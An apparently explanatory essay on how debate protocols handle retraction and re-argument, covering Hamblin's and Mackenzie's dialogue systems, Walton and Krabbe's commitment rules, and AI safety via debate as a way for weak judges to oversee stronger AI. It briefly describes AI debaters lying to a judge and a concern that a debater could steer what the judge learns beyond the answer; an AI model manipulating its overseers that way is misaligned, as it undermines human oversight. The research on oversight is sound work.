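# Retraction and re-argument in debate protocols: can a debate verdict treat any claim as settled?

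## Two kinds of regulated debate, and three meanings of "settled"

A debate protocol is a set of rules that determine who speaks when in an argument, what a speaker may say at each point, and how the argument ends. Two research traditions have produced such protocols. In the older one, philosophers and computer scientists who study argumentation design formal dialogue systems, which describe how two parties can resolve a disagreement in an orderly way. In the younger one, AI safety researchers have two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who then picks the winner. The researchers aim to make it possible to oversee AI systems on questions the overseer could not answer alone.

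In an argument, a speaker may grant a point and later take it back (retraction), or lose a point and raise it again (re-argument). A debate protocol has to handle both, because each side builds its case partly on what the other has already accepted. In AI debate, they also matter because people want to rely on the judge's decision, the verdict, even though the debate has examined only a small part of the reasoning behind the answer. Whether people may treat any claim in such a debate as settled depends on what "settled" means, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

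### The parts of a dialogue system

Medieval logicians already studied rule-governed disputation, but the modern work probably starts with Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970), according to the survey in Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006). Hamblin defined a "dialectical system" as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010).

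Participants in such a system usually take the role of proponent, who holds the disputed thesis, or opponent, who doubts it. The common moves in Prakken's survey are claiming something, asking why, giving reasons, conceding, retracting, and asking for the other side's opinion. The protocol in the narrow sense specifies which moves are legal at each point. Effect rules determine how each move changes the participants' commitment stores, which are public lists of the statements each participant currently stands by. In most systems a claim or concession adds a statement to the speaker's store and a retraction removes one, though Hamblin's own rules have some peculiarities. Other rules determine when the dialogue ends and who has won. Some systems add a context of fixed knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case.

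The store need not match what anyone believes. In Prakken's example, a defendant maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Walton and Johnson see Hamblin's approach as a radical departure because it replaces the dominant account of rationality, which is about agents who update their beliefs, with an account of what two parties accept in a dialogue.

Commitments also differ in whether the speaker must defend them. A speaker must defend an assertion if challenged, but not a concession, which only lets the other side use the statement as a premise.

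Prakken illustrates all this with a dispute about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he answers that it has an airbag. She concedes that it has an airbag but denies that this makes the car safe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that newspapers reported this but replies that they are poor sources on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul retracts his claim.

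Under the usual effect rules, Paul ends the dialogue committed to the claims that the car has an airbag, that the newspaper reports exist and that newspapers are unreliable. Olga ends it committed to the airbag, the reports, the high speed and the claim that the car is not safe. Paul has lost, but he never conceded the point about speed, and his retraction removed "my car is safe" from his commitments without adding the opposite. The two parties have therefore not agreed on why the car is unsafe, or even on whether it is.

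In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the parties' commitments alone decide who wins. The proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes language models arguing under similar rules, adapted from Prakken, in which the dialogue stops when one side concedes the other's original claim or retracts its own. Prakken contrasts pure persuasion with conflict resolution, where the outcome can depend on something other than the parties' commitments. For example, a court can convict a suspect who has maintained his innocence throughout. AI debate is a form of conflict resolution, since a judge decides the outcome and neither debater has to concede.

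### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and may be told to reward the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. The verdicts are used to train the agents, and after training the system can answer without a debate.

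On its own, a weak judge cannot tell a good answer to a hard question from a bad answer that is well argued. An opponent at least as capable as the speaker can, and it has every reason to point out the flaw, which gives the judge a reason to trust the result. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post on the proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Irving and colleagues prefer a comparison with the board game Go, where a novice cannot say whether a master's move was good but can let two masters play on from it and count the score at the end. The argument depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments must determine whether it holds in any given setting. A theoretical argument also suggests that optimal debate lets a judge decide questions far harder than it could check unaided,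 but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observe in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this argument assumed an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of steps.

The 2018 paper gives a small example in which two agents debate where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, then towards Alice when she points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure. The judge may have felt sure after hearing "Bali" and again after hearing about the passport, but each time an important fact was still missing.

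Suppose that Alice, instead of raising the passport, had changed her answer to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Holding Alice to her first answer helps a short debate stand in for a long one. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints (beaches, summer temperatures, the date), too large to show to a person. A debate follows a single path through this tree, and that path is evidence about the rest only if each side has picked its strongest line and stays on it.

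Their one experiment gives this some support. Two search programs could see a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of games. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%. The judge did much better when the liar could not change its story during the debate, although this was a toy experiment in which the programs had no way to reveal false pixels, whereas debaters who use sentences can make false statements.

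### The problem of retraction

Argumentation theorists had found the same difficulty among human speakers. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) starts from two conflicting intuitions.

On the one hand, retraction is a nuisance and sometimes worse. For example, one speaker asks whether a certain man is trustworthy, and the other says yes. The first concludes that they must accept the man's statement, and the other answers, "Perhaps he is not really trustworthy." The first speaker has now lost a premise she counted on and needs for her case. Krabbe stresses that better records would not help, because she loses the premise even if a scorekeeper registers every commitment accurately and nobody denies having said anything. Krabbe finds that one of Hamblin's systems lets both parties retract forever, so neither can count on keeping a premise long enough to use it.

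A person who never retracts anything, even when faced with cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable discussant. Someone who is shown to have contradicted themselves has to give up one of the two statements, and a dispute can't end in agreement unless somebody changes position. In Krabbe's shortest example, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter says "Well, maybe not." The discussion is successful, though not deep. In the next example, Peter answers that the almanac says so, and Olga accepts this and gives up her doubt. Krabbe counts both as retractions. In the stricter sense of removing a statement from one's own store, only Peter retracts, while Olga concedes. But both change their position, and the rules should permit either change.

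The problem of retraction is to find rules that allow retractions where they are required or at least harmless, and that forbid or penalise them where they would wreck the discussion. Krabbe thinks that the right rules depend on the type of dialogue and the type of commitment, and that a good model may use strict rules in some parts of a debate and lenient rules in others.

By this standard, the 2018 proposal's treatment of Hawaii is very strict. It protects Bob, whose reply to Alaska would otherwise have been wasted, but an agent that discovers halfway through that Hawaii is the best choice gains nothing by admitting it. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They reply that they are interested in the end point of training, where an agent already uses the best arguments available and would have opened with Hawaii. It is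 much less clear how far this defence applies to real systems, which stop short of that end point.

### Binding, closed, and safe to reuse

Calling a claim settled may mean that it binds a speaker. While the claim is in her commitment store, the other side may argue from it and hold her to the consequences. This status concerns her position in the dialogue and implies nothing about whether the claim is true or whether she may retract it later.

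They may instead mean that the claim is closed for the rest of the debate, so neither side can reopen it, or can do so only by losing or walking away. Some dialogues have agreed starting points of this kind, and Krabbe holds that a participant who withdraws one abandons the dialogue. These points are fixed only within a particular dialogue. In Krabbe's example, a principle that doctors take for granted in a medical discussion may be open to dispute in a philosophical one.

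Or they may mean that the claim is safe to rely on in later debates, by people who took no part in the original one and do not intend to repeat it. This is a much stronger demand, because the claim now needs enough support to hold up in a different argument with different opponents, whatever rules the earlier debaters agreed on. Argumentation theorists are wary of promising so much. In *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*, Krabbe (2007) examines the rules by which one well-known school, pragma-dialectics, declares a standpoint conclusively defended. He finds that "conclusive" is always relative to one discussion, with its own starting points and antagonist, and that the parties may reopen the matter. He quotes the school's founders, van Eemeren and Grootendorst, as saying that argument can never settle a dispute once and for all.

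Another of Krabbe's skating dialogues shows how a claim can be binding without being closed or safe to reuse. Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, and Olga asks why. Peter asks whether she would agree that the almanac is right, and she says yes. He may now use the almanac against her. If it forecasts fine weather, she cannot reject the forecast while her concession stands. But the question of the almanac's reliability remains open, because under lenient rules Olga may change her mind about something she freely granted. In a variant of the dialogue, she lets Peter's report of what the almanac says pass, then later remarks that perhaps it is not in the almanac after all. Nor is the almanac's reliability safe to reuse in a second debate, since Olga may have accepted it with no evidence beyond Peter's request. Krabbe considers it a mistake for Peter to demand her reasons, because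 a concession carries no duty of defence.

A claim can also be closed without being safe to reuse, a problem that is more pressing in AI debate. Suppose Alice resigns after Bob's remark about the two-week passport service. The verdict is Bali, and nobody will contest the two weeks any more in that debate. The figure may be correct, or it may be wrong and Alice failed to notice. It may also be wrong by only a few days, and she saw that Alaska would lose anyway. A later debate about a trip that starts in thirteen days could not simply reuse the figure. The 2018 proposal also does not provide for such reuse, since it treats each debate as an independent game.

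Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict need not determine which arguments the debaters used to support it. They worry that a debater can exploit this freedom to influence what the judge learns besides the answer. The same freedom creates a more basic problem for reusing claims, because trusting the verdict does not by itself justify trusting any particular claim that helped to produce it. Bob might have won with the passport service, or with a remark that the traveller's old passport is still valid, and the verdict for Bali would have been the same.

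## How a commitment store records and deletes claims

A claim that is settled in the weakest sense binds its speaker for as long as it stays in her commitment store. How useful this is to the other side depends on how claims enter the store and how easily they leave it. In *Fallacies*, Hamblin gave rules for adding and removing claims, which he called the Why-Because System with Questions. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, restate the rules, shorten the name to H, and apply the system to a dialogue in which one player accepts a claim, drops it and then accepts it again.

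### Hamblin's five moves

Two players, White and Black, take turns, and White goes first. Each has a store that holds a finite set of statements, which includes the system's axioms from the start. On each turn, a player makes one of five kinds of move, except that he may combine a withdrawal with a challenge.

Stating S puts S in the speaker's store. It also puts S in the hearer's store, unless the hearer's next move is to state the opposite, say that he has no commitment to S, or ask "Why S?" If he asks why, S stays out of his store until he accepts the reasons, either openly or by not objecting to them. A hearer who changes the subject also accepts S, so if White says that the shop on the corner is open and Black answers that it looks like rain, Black has accepted that the shop is open.

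The move "No commitment S" deletes S from the speaker's store. A player can use it to delete any statement except an axiom, and can delete several statements at once. He can also use it to keep out a statement he never accepted. The deletion does not affect the other player's store. If White states S, Black does not object, and White then withdraws S, Black remains committed to S until he withdraws it too.

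"Question S, T?" offers the hearer alternatives. If White asks whether the shop closes at five or at six, "it closes at five or at six" goes into White's store, and into Black's unless Black rejects it. Black may choose one of the hours, or deny that it is either. He may also keep the claim out of his store by saying that he has no commitment to "five or six". If he instead says that he has no commitment to five and none to six, he is still committed to the shop's closing at one of the two hours.

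A player may ask "Why S?" to request a reason for S, unless S is an axiom. The hearer can reply by denying S or declaring no commitment to it. Otherwise S goes into his store, if it is not there already, and he has to defend it. He can offer a statement that is equivalent to S by definition, or a pair of statements, T and "if T then S". A player may state two things at once only when offering such a pair, and both go into the stores on the same terms as a single statement.

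"Resolve S" is for a hearer who has committed himself to both S and its negation. He must answer "No commitment S" or "No commitment not-S", and he does not have to give a reason for his choice.

### Why a store may contain a contradiction

Hamblin considered a rule that would keep every store consistent and decided against it. Such a rule, he argued, presupposes "the ability to detect even very remote consequences of what is stored". Twenty statements can contradict each other in a way that takes a long proof to discover, and nobody could apply the rule without first finding the proof. Hamblin also thought the rule would make some uses of the game senseless, such as arguments in which one person shows another that his views conflict, because the rule would never allow a player's views to conflict.

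Hamblin's commitment stores are not closed under logical consequence, so a player is not automatically committed to everything that follows from what he has accepted. Woods and Walton contrast this with a reading they call "rather natural", on which a person is committed to whatever follows from something he believes. On that reading, a store with even one claim in it would be infinite, because "the shop is open" implies "the shop is open or it is Tuesday", and further alternatives can be added without end. Hamblin's stores are finite, and he denied that they describe anyone's psychology. A hearer who says nothing ends up with the same commitments whether he was persuaded or wasn't listening.

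Hamblin allowed that a particular system might count "very immediate" consequences as commitments. He also left particular systems to define what happens when a player committed to S and to "if S then T" then withdraws T. H has no rule for this case, and the dialogue that Woods and Walton constructed depends on it.

### White changes his mind twice

Hamblin discussed two further rules that are used with H. A player may ask "Why S?" only if the hearer is committed to S and the player is not, because otherwise the question is academic. A player who defends a claim may use only statements already in both players' commitment stores. This second rule is meant to block circular reasoning.

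Let A be "the shop is open", B "its lights are on" and C "it sells batteries". Both players accept throughout that if A then B, and that if B then A. The table shows each store after each move, except for these two conditionals and the axioms, which never change.

| Move | White's store | Black's store |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B | A, B |
| 1. White: Why A? | B | A, B |
| 1. Black: Statements B, if B then A | B | A, B |
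| 2. White: Statement A | A, B | A, B |
| 2. Black: Statement C | A, B | A, B, C |
| 3. White: No commitment B; why B? | A, C | A, B, C |
| 3. Black: Statements A, if A then B | A, C | A, B, C |
| 4. White: Statement B | A, B, C | A, B, C |

White can see that the lights are on but has not yet accepted that the shop is open, so he asks why Black thinks it is. Black points to the lights, White concedes that the shop is open, and Black moves on to the batteries. Then White "gets the jitters", as Woods and Walton put it, and wonders whether he only saw a reflection. He may not challenge his own commitment, so he withdraws the claim that the lights are on before asking for a reason to believe it. Black answers that the shop is open, and that if it is open then its lights are on. White has accepted both statements, so he accepts again that the lights are on.

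White also becomes committed to C. Woods and Walton's description of the dialogue does not mention this, but it follows from the rule about silence, because White does not object in the next move after Black's remark about the batteries.

White's only reason for conceding A was B, yet A stays in his store when he withdraws B. "No commitment B" deletes B and nothing else. The store is a plain list, and as Woods and Walton observe, nothing in the rules even marks White's second move as a response to the reason Black had just given. Black can therefore use A to win back the claim that A had rested on. (Woods and Walton leave open whether this makes the dialogue circular.)

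They call White inconsistent at his third move, and say that he should also have withdrawn either A or "if A then B". They are right that he should have, but the statements left in his store do not contradict each other. His fault is declining an obvious consequence of them. So "Resolve B" does not help Black here, because Black would be asking White to drop either B or not-B, and White holds neither. If White had gone further and stated not-B, the statements in his store would have contradicted each other, but the store still would not have contained both a statement and its negation.

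*Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes DL3, a later system by Girle that builds on Hamblin's and Mackenzie's work and keeps better records than H. When a player defends Q by citing P, both stores receive P, the conditional "if P then Q", and an entry that links these to Q and to the challenge they answered. Anyone can then look up why Q is there. A player who later challenges P loses both P and this entry. H has no such entries, so a player must work out from the transcript what a withdrawal has undermined.

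### Retraction without end, and a game without retraction

White can continue after his fourth move by withdrawing A and asking why A. Black will cite B and "if B then A", which both players now hold again, and White will accept A. Then White can withdraw B. The rules allow all of this, and because they treat the players alike, Black can do the same to White. A player can answer any question, challenge or resolution demand with "no commitment", and can also volunteer it at any other time, without penalty. Krabbe objected to this endless retraction, and later authors have proposed various limits and penalties.

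The two additional rules do not help, although they do rule out another kind of endless dialogue. Prakken notes that in many dialogue systems a player can challenge a claim, then the reason for it, then the reason for that reason, and so on. In H with the additional rules, every reason is a statement that the challenger already accepts, and he may not challenge what he accepts, so he has to keep retracting statements in order to keep asking why.

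Hamblin also wrote a formal version of the medieval Obligation Game that has no provision for retraction. In the medieval exercise, an opponent put statements to a respondent, who had to answer them by fixed rules without contradicting himself. Retraction would defeat the test, because the respondent could get out of any contradiction by deleting an earlier concession.

Under such a rule, White could not have made his third move, and Black could have relied on B for the rest of the dialogue. But a player could not withdraw a mistaken concession. If the lights really were a reflection, White would have no way to say so. Woods and Walton mention the Obligation Game to show that a game can be interesting without retraction. They do not recommend it as a general model of argument, and Hamblin's main purpose in all these games was to study the traditional fallacies.

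### What Mackenzie's DC changes

In *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, Mackenzie (1979) studied circular argument in a system called DC. DC is non-cumulative, meaning that players can lose commitments, as they can in H. Its five kinds of move are much like H's but affect the stores differently.

A statement in DC goes into both players' stores at once, before the hearer can object. Prakken writes that the hearer can end this commitment only by challenging the statement, but the specification in Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng (2000), *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games*, lets a player withdraw a commitment however he acquired it. A question changes neither store, so a player can no longer add an assumption to the other's store by asking about it.

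A challenge does more than in H. Bench-Capon, Dunne and Leng, in *Interacting with Knowledge Based Systems Through Dialogue Games*, write out its effect. If player A asks "Why s?" at round n, then

C(n, A) = C(n−1, A) ∪ {Why s?} − {s}

C(n, B) = C(n−1, B) ∪ {s}

where C(n, A) is A's store after round n. The challenger loses s, if he had it, and the other player gains it, if he did not. White's combined move, "No commitment B; why B?", thus becomes a single move. The challenge itself also goes on record in the challenger's store, and while it is there the other player may not offer s as a reason for anything. Mackenzie uses this to stop circular arguments.

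The larger change is to resolution demands, which have two forms in DC. A player can make the first when his opponent's commitments are "immediately" inconsistent, and the opponent must then withdraw one of them. He can make the second when his opponent withdraws or challenges an immediate consequence of statements the opponent still accepts. The opponent must then affirm the consequence or withdraw one of the statements that imply it. H had no such rule to apply to White's third move. Under DC, Black could reply, "Resolve: if A, and if A then B, then B," and White would have to affirm B, withdraw A or withdraw the conditional.

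The restriction to "immediate" consequences is deliberate, because people do not see every consequence of what they say. In Prakken's example, p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" immediately imply q, but not r. A player who accepts all three premises and doubts r cannot face a demand until q itself is in his store. Even then, he has to respond only if the other player notices the conflict and makes the demand.

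Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, finds resolution demands too rigid for rules that have exceptions. In his example, a speaker accepts that a tax cut will produce a budget deficit, and his opponent reminds him that the European Union fines countries for deficits. In ordinary argument, the speaker can reply that France and Germany also have deficits and that nobody is likely to enforce the rule against them. But if he has accepted "if there is a deficit, there will be a fine" in DC, a resolution demand leaves no room for an exception, so he must accept the fine, deny the deficit or give up the rule.

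In DC, players may never withdraw or challenge a conditional whose consequent follows immediately from its antecedent, such as "if A, and if A then B, then B". Without this protection, White could answer Black's demand by accepting both premises and doubting that the conclusion follows. DL3 has the same prohibitions, and *Dialethic Dialogue* reports an objection to them from Woods. Some logicians reject the inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. If the rules count it as an immediate consequence, they settle the matter before the debate begins, and these logicians cannot raise it. Priest and Mackenzie have suggested a more modest reading, in which the protected conditionals need not be logically valid and have a privileged place in the dialogue because people accept them or argue by them.

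DC's other rules cause problems in much more ordinary debates. In *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003) had two simple programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment under a slightly amended DC, with a referee program to enforce the rules. Across four debates, the researchers judged 19 of 258 legal moves to be fallacious and 24 of the referee's 35 objections to be mistaken. These counts depend on their own sense of what is reasonable, and the programs picked their moves at random, so the rates are weak evidence of how often sensible people would have problems. The individual failures are more informative, and several result directly from what goes into the stores.

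In one exchange, Chris asks whether capital punishment is acceptable. Simon says it is, and Chris denies it. Simon then demands that Chris resolve the contradiction in his store. Chris has made only one statement, but Simon's statement went into Chris's store as soon as Simon made it. In H, Chris's denial would have kept it out.

DC's rule against pointless repetition can also force a retraction. The rule forbids players to state anything that both of them already accept. In one debate, both stores had come to contain "capital punishment is acceptable" and its negation. When Simon asked Chris whether capital punishment was acceptable, the referee rejected "yes" and then "no", because both stores already contained both answers. Chris could only answer that he was not sure, which removed a claim he had been trying to affirm.

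The same rule would have prevented Black from answering White as he did. In Woods and Walton's dialogue, Black had to draw his reasons from statements that both players already accepted. In DC he may not state such statements, and has to make his point through a resolution demand instead. Yuan and colleagues think it unreasonable to stop a debater from citing an agreed statement in reply to a challenge. The restriction does seem strange, since one of the main uses of an agreed statement is to argue from it.

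A third failure is that a challenge stays on record after a player has answered it. Simon challenged the claim that innocent people get killed, Chris gave a reason, and Simon did not dispute the claim again. When Chris later used the claim to support another one, the referee stopped him for begging the question, because Simon's "Why?" was still on record. Mackenzie later amended the rule so that a player may cite a challenged statement, provided it follows by a single step of *modus ponens* (from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q") from what the challenger accepts.

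None of this makes a DC dialogue end. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that the game has no final state and that players can introduce new claims at any time. A resolution demand may even lead to more retraction. White can answer Black's demand about B by withdrawing A, and no rule stops him from stating A again a few turns later.

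## Rules that limit or penalise retraction

In Hamblin's game, a player can withdraw almost anything at any time without losing anything else. Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) combines Hamblin's lenient dialogues with the much stricter games of the logician Paul Lorenzen. Its rules leave people free to change their minds but penalise some changes. The type of a commitment determines whether a speaker may withdraw it, and withdrawing one commitment often forces the speaker to withdraw others. Krabbe restates this solution in his paper on the problem of retraction and corrects one of its rules.

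### Which commitments a speaker may withdraw

Krabbe sorts commitments by whether the speaker must defend them and whether she can withdraw them. An assertion is a statement she must defend if the other side challenges it, and any other commitment is a mere concession. A concession is mutable if she can withdraw it at all in the same dialogue, and otherwise fixed. A mutable concession is a presumption if the other side may ask her to justify withdrawing it, and otherwise a free concession. Fixed concessions are either axioms or principles, depending on how they became fixed.

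| Type | Must the speaker defend it? | May she withdraw it? | Must she justify withdrawing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Yes, except in strict dialogues | No |
| Presumption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Free concession | No | Yes, in lenient dialogues | No |
| Principle | No | Not in this dialogue | Does not arise |
| Axiom | No | Not in this dialogue | Does not arise |

A speaker has to defend an assertion, but she does not have to defend withdrawing it because, according to Krabbe, she is then giving in to her opponent. However, if she withdraws the thesis she set out to defend, she loses the dispute about it, and if she withdraws one of her reasons, she usually loses others too.

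A speaker who withdraws a presumption must argue for the withdrawal. Suppose Wilma says that the fine skating weather is holding because the almanac says so, and Bruce answers, "So what?" If people generally presume that the almanac is right, Wilma can reply, "You usually trust the almanac. Why not in this case?" Bruce then has to explain what is wrong with the almanac this time. He carries the burden of proof for that part of the dialogue, although Wilma made the original claim. Krabbe adds that these withdrawals often make for interesting dialogue, since they usually mean something unexpected has come up. He sees no point in demanding reasons when a speaker takes back something she freely granted, because the discussion would drift away from the thesis.

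Axioms are concessions that both parties have agreed to keep in force throughout the dialogue. A principle may bind only one party and can become fixed partway through. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Olga doubts the almanac, and Peter objects that she has always said she trusts it completely and that her whole position implies this. Olga admits it. Peter has exposed what Walton and Krabbe call a dark-side commitment, which a person holds without having stated it in the dialogue and perhaps without being aware of it. Krabbe suggests that Olga should not be able to withdraw such a commitment for the rest of the dialogue, since she would be tampering with her own deeply held views. If those views really have changed, she closes this dialogue and may start another. Peter need not trust the almanac himself and may accept it just for the sake of argument.

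Dark-side commitments are the least practical part of the classification. Prakken leaves them out of his discussion of the system because they are hard to model on a computer when even the people who hold them may not know it. They also make it impossible to tell from the public record alone which moves are legal. An observer can read that Olga admitted trusting the almanac but cannot tell whether she is deeply convinced or gave way because Peter was insistent, and the suggested rule makes her admission irrevocable only if she is deeply convinced.

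### Withdrawing part of one's own argument

Walton and Krabbe call the rules for further withdrawals stability adjustments. One applies to a speaker's own arguments (internal) and the other to arguments that the other side has put to her (external). Both are recursive, meaning that the rule applies again to each statement it has just removed. One of Krabbe's skating dialogues is small enough to work through in full. It contains these statements:

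- p: the fine skating weather is holding
- q: the almanac says so
- r: the almanac is right about such things
- s: John says that the almanac says so
- t: John is right about what he says

Peter argues for p from q and r together, and for q from s. He never states r or t, but his argument needs them, so he is committed to them as well.

If Peter withdraws r, the almanac's forecast no longer supports p, so q falls too. Then s and t fall, because he introduced them only to support q. Only p remains, and Peter needs a new argument for it. If he instead withdraws s, t falls too, because John's reliability matters only if John said something. But q, r and p all remain. The internal adjustment removes the reasons that worked together with the withdrawn statement and the reasons that supported it, but not the conclusion that the statement supported. Peter still holds q, that the almanac forecasts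 fine weather, but now has nothing to back it up. If Olga challenges q and he cannot find another reason, he has to give up q, and then r falls as well.

The rule is meant to keep the discussion relevant. In Krabbe's example, Peter stops citing the almanac and turns to weather reports instead, and Olga then asks whether John is to be trusted. Peter no longer relies on John, so Krabbe regards her question as a straw man, an attack on a position her opponent does not hold. When q is retracted, therefore, Peter has only stopped using it as a reason. He may still believe that the almanac forecasts fine weather, and nobody has found that it says something else.

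In Walton and Krabbe's rules, every assertion is also a concession, and Prakken notes that their system for lenient dialogues has separate moves for withdrawing each. If Peter has asserted s in a dialogue with Olga, he can stop using it as a reason and give up his duty to defend it, while still letting her use it as a premise. He cannot keep s as one of his own reasons while forbidding her to argue from it.

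This last point gives some protection to people who rely on a concession. Wilma says that the skating weather is holding because the almanac predicts a good season. Bruce replies that it also predicts a storm. Wilma asks why they should trust the almanac, and Bruce answers that if they shouldn't, she has no reason to expect good skating. Krabbe reads Bruce's reply as a demand that she either accept the almanac or give up the argument she based on it. Wilma gives up the almanac and turns to the weather reports. She may do so without explaining why, but she could not have rejected the almanac's prediction of a storm and kept its prediction of a good season.

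### Reed's correction

Walton and Krabbe's original internal rule removed too much. Suppose Peter had cited both the almanac and the weather reports as separate reasons for p. If he then withdraws the almanac, the original rule also removes the weather reports, because they are reasons for the same conclusion. But the reports support p whether or not the almanac is reliable. Krabbe credits Reed's *Commentary on Krabbe* (1999) with convincing him that the rule had overlooked this kind of argument. He now applies the rule only to linked reasons, which support the conclusion together, and not to convergent reasons, which support it independently.

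Under Freeman's test, premises are linked if one has to take them together to see why they are a relevant reason for the conclusion, and convergent if each is a reason by itself. "The almanac says so" gives Olga no reason to believe anything about the weather unless the almanac is right about such things, so q and r are linked. The weather reports count as a reason on their own, though they rely on the unstated premise that such reports are reliable.

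Many arguments are harder to sort. *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) grants that the distinction is easy to grasp intuitively but questions whether it is real. Freeman defends the distinction and argues that one can tell linked from convergent premises without first judging how strong the argument is. The dispute matters for commitment stores because two players who disagree about an argument's structure will also disagree about what is left after a withdrawal. If Peter had cited a falling temperature and a clear sky, he might say that each points to frost, while Olga might say that only the combination does. If he then withdrew the clear sky, he would think he still had a reason, and she would think he had none. A protocol could avoid some of these disputes by requiring speakers to declare which reasons work together when they give them.

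### Refusing a conclusion after accepting the premises

Olga has made no argument of her own about the skating, so the external rule applies to her rather than the internal one. It starts from the principle that someone who concedes all the premises of an argument, including the unstated ones, must also concede the conclusion. If she refuses the conclusion, she has to refuse at least one premise. If Peter has argued for that premise, she also has to refuse one of that argument's premises, and so on.

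In the dialogue, Olga hears that John told Peter about the almanac and says, "I see." When Peter asks whether she now agrees about the weather, she says it depends, and asks whether the almanac really said so and what exactly John said. In Krabbe's reconstruction, she refuses p, so she has to refuse q or r, and she refuses q. Peter supported q with s and t, so she also has to refuse one of these. She refuses s, which she had accepted a moment earlier.

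The table compares what happens to the two speakers. It assumes that Peter has made the whole argument and that Olga has conceded all five statements.

| Statement withdrawn | If Peter withdraws it, he also loses | If Olga withdraws it, she must also withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| s | t | nothing |
| r | q, then s and t | nothing |
| q | r, s and t | s or t |
| p | the dispute | q or r, and if q, then s or t |

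When Olga withdraws s or r, she does not automatically withdraw anything else. She may still accept that the weather is holding, perhaps for reasons of her own. But once she has withdrawn s, she can withdraw q without further consequence, and once she has withdrawn r, she can do the same with p.

Krabbe argues that these rules can hold a player to her commitments because withdrawing one statement may lead to others that are harder to withdraw. A player may not mind withdrawing three statements instead of one, but she may reach a presumption, which she would have to argue against, or an axiom or principle, which she cannot withdraw at all. She may also reach one of her own reasons, and withdrawing it under the internal rule damages her own case.

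Prakken gives an example in which a player faces such a choice. Black has conceded f before the dialogue starts, and he uses j as a reason in one of his own arguments. White argues for a thesis, a, from f and j. Black accepts that if f and j, then a. His commitments now imply White's thesis, so in the same turn he must either concede it or withdraw one of the statements that imply it. He withdraws f. Withdrawing j would have undone part of his own argument, but he was not using f to support anything.

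Black's choice makes sense as play, but it is weak evidence of which statement is false. He may have much better evidence for f than for j. The rule requires only that he withdraw something, so he has every reason to pick the statement whose loss hurts his position least, even if another is more doubtful. Someone who later reads his commitment store as a list of what survived criticism would therefore be misled, because players tend to withdraw free concessions and keep their own reasons, which would hurt their position more to lose.

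The external rule deals with the fault that Woods and Walton found in White's behaviour under Hamblin's rules. According to Prakken, the system for lenient dialogues does not let a player withdraw a statement that his remaining commitments imply. To withdraw "the lights are on", White would have to give up another statement as well. But he could give up "if the shop is open, its lights are on" and still accept that the shop was open, though he had accepted this only because of the lights. Neither adjustment removes a conclusion that has lost its only support.

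### A strict dialogue inside a lenient one

A discussion under these rules can still get stuck if Peter is sure that Olga's commitments imply something, but she does not see it and refuses to concede. Mackenzie's resolution demand works only for immediate consequences, so it does not help when the disputed consequence is several steps away. For such cases Walton and Krabbe embed a strict dialogue in the permissive one. In Krabbe's description, Peter demands that they debate the issue under strict rules, and they suspend the permissive discussion. Neither side may then withdraw anything until the retraction that closes the strict dialogue. If Peter wins, Olga must concede the point, and if he loses, the permissive discussion resumes where it stopped.

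The strict part is a game about logical consequence. Suppose Olga has conceded three things: the frost will last until Friday; if it does, the ice will be ten centimetres thick; and if the ice is that thick, the canal is safe. She refuses to concede that the canal is safe. Peter's thesis is that the canal is safe, and he may use only what she has already granted to defend it. He begins with the frost, which she cannot dispute, so she has to grant the thickness of the ice. He then uses the thickness to make her grant that the canal is safe. Because she has now granted his thesis, she can no longer attack it, and he wins.

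Back in the lenient discussion, Olga could in principle withdraw her new concession at once, which would make the strict dialogue a waste of time. Krabbe therefore lets her withdraw it only if she also withdraws at least one of the concessions that she made before the strict dialogue and that Peter used to win it. She cannot keep all three concessions and go back to doubting the canal, but she can doubt it if she also says, for example, that the frost may not last after all.

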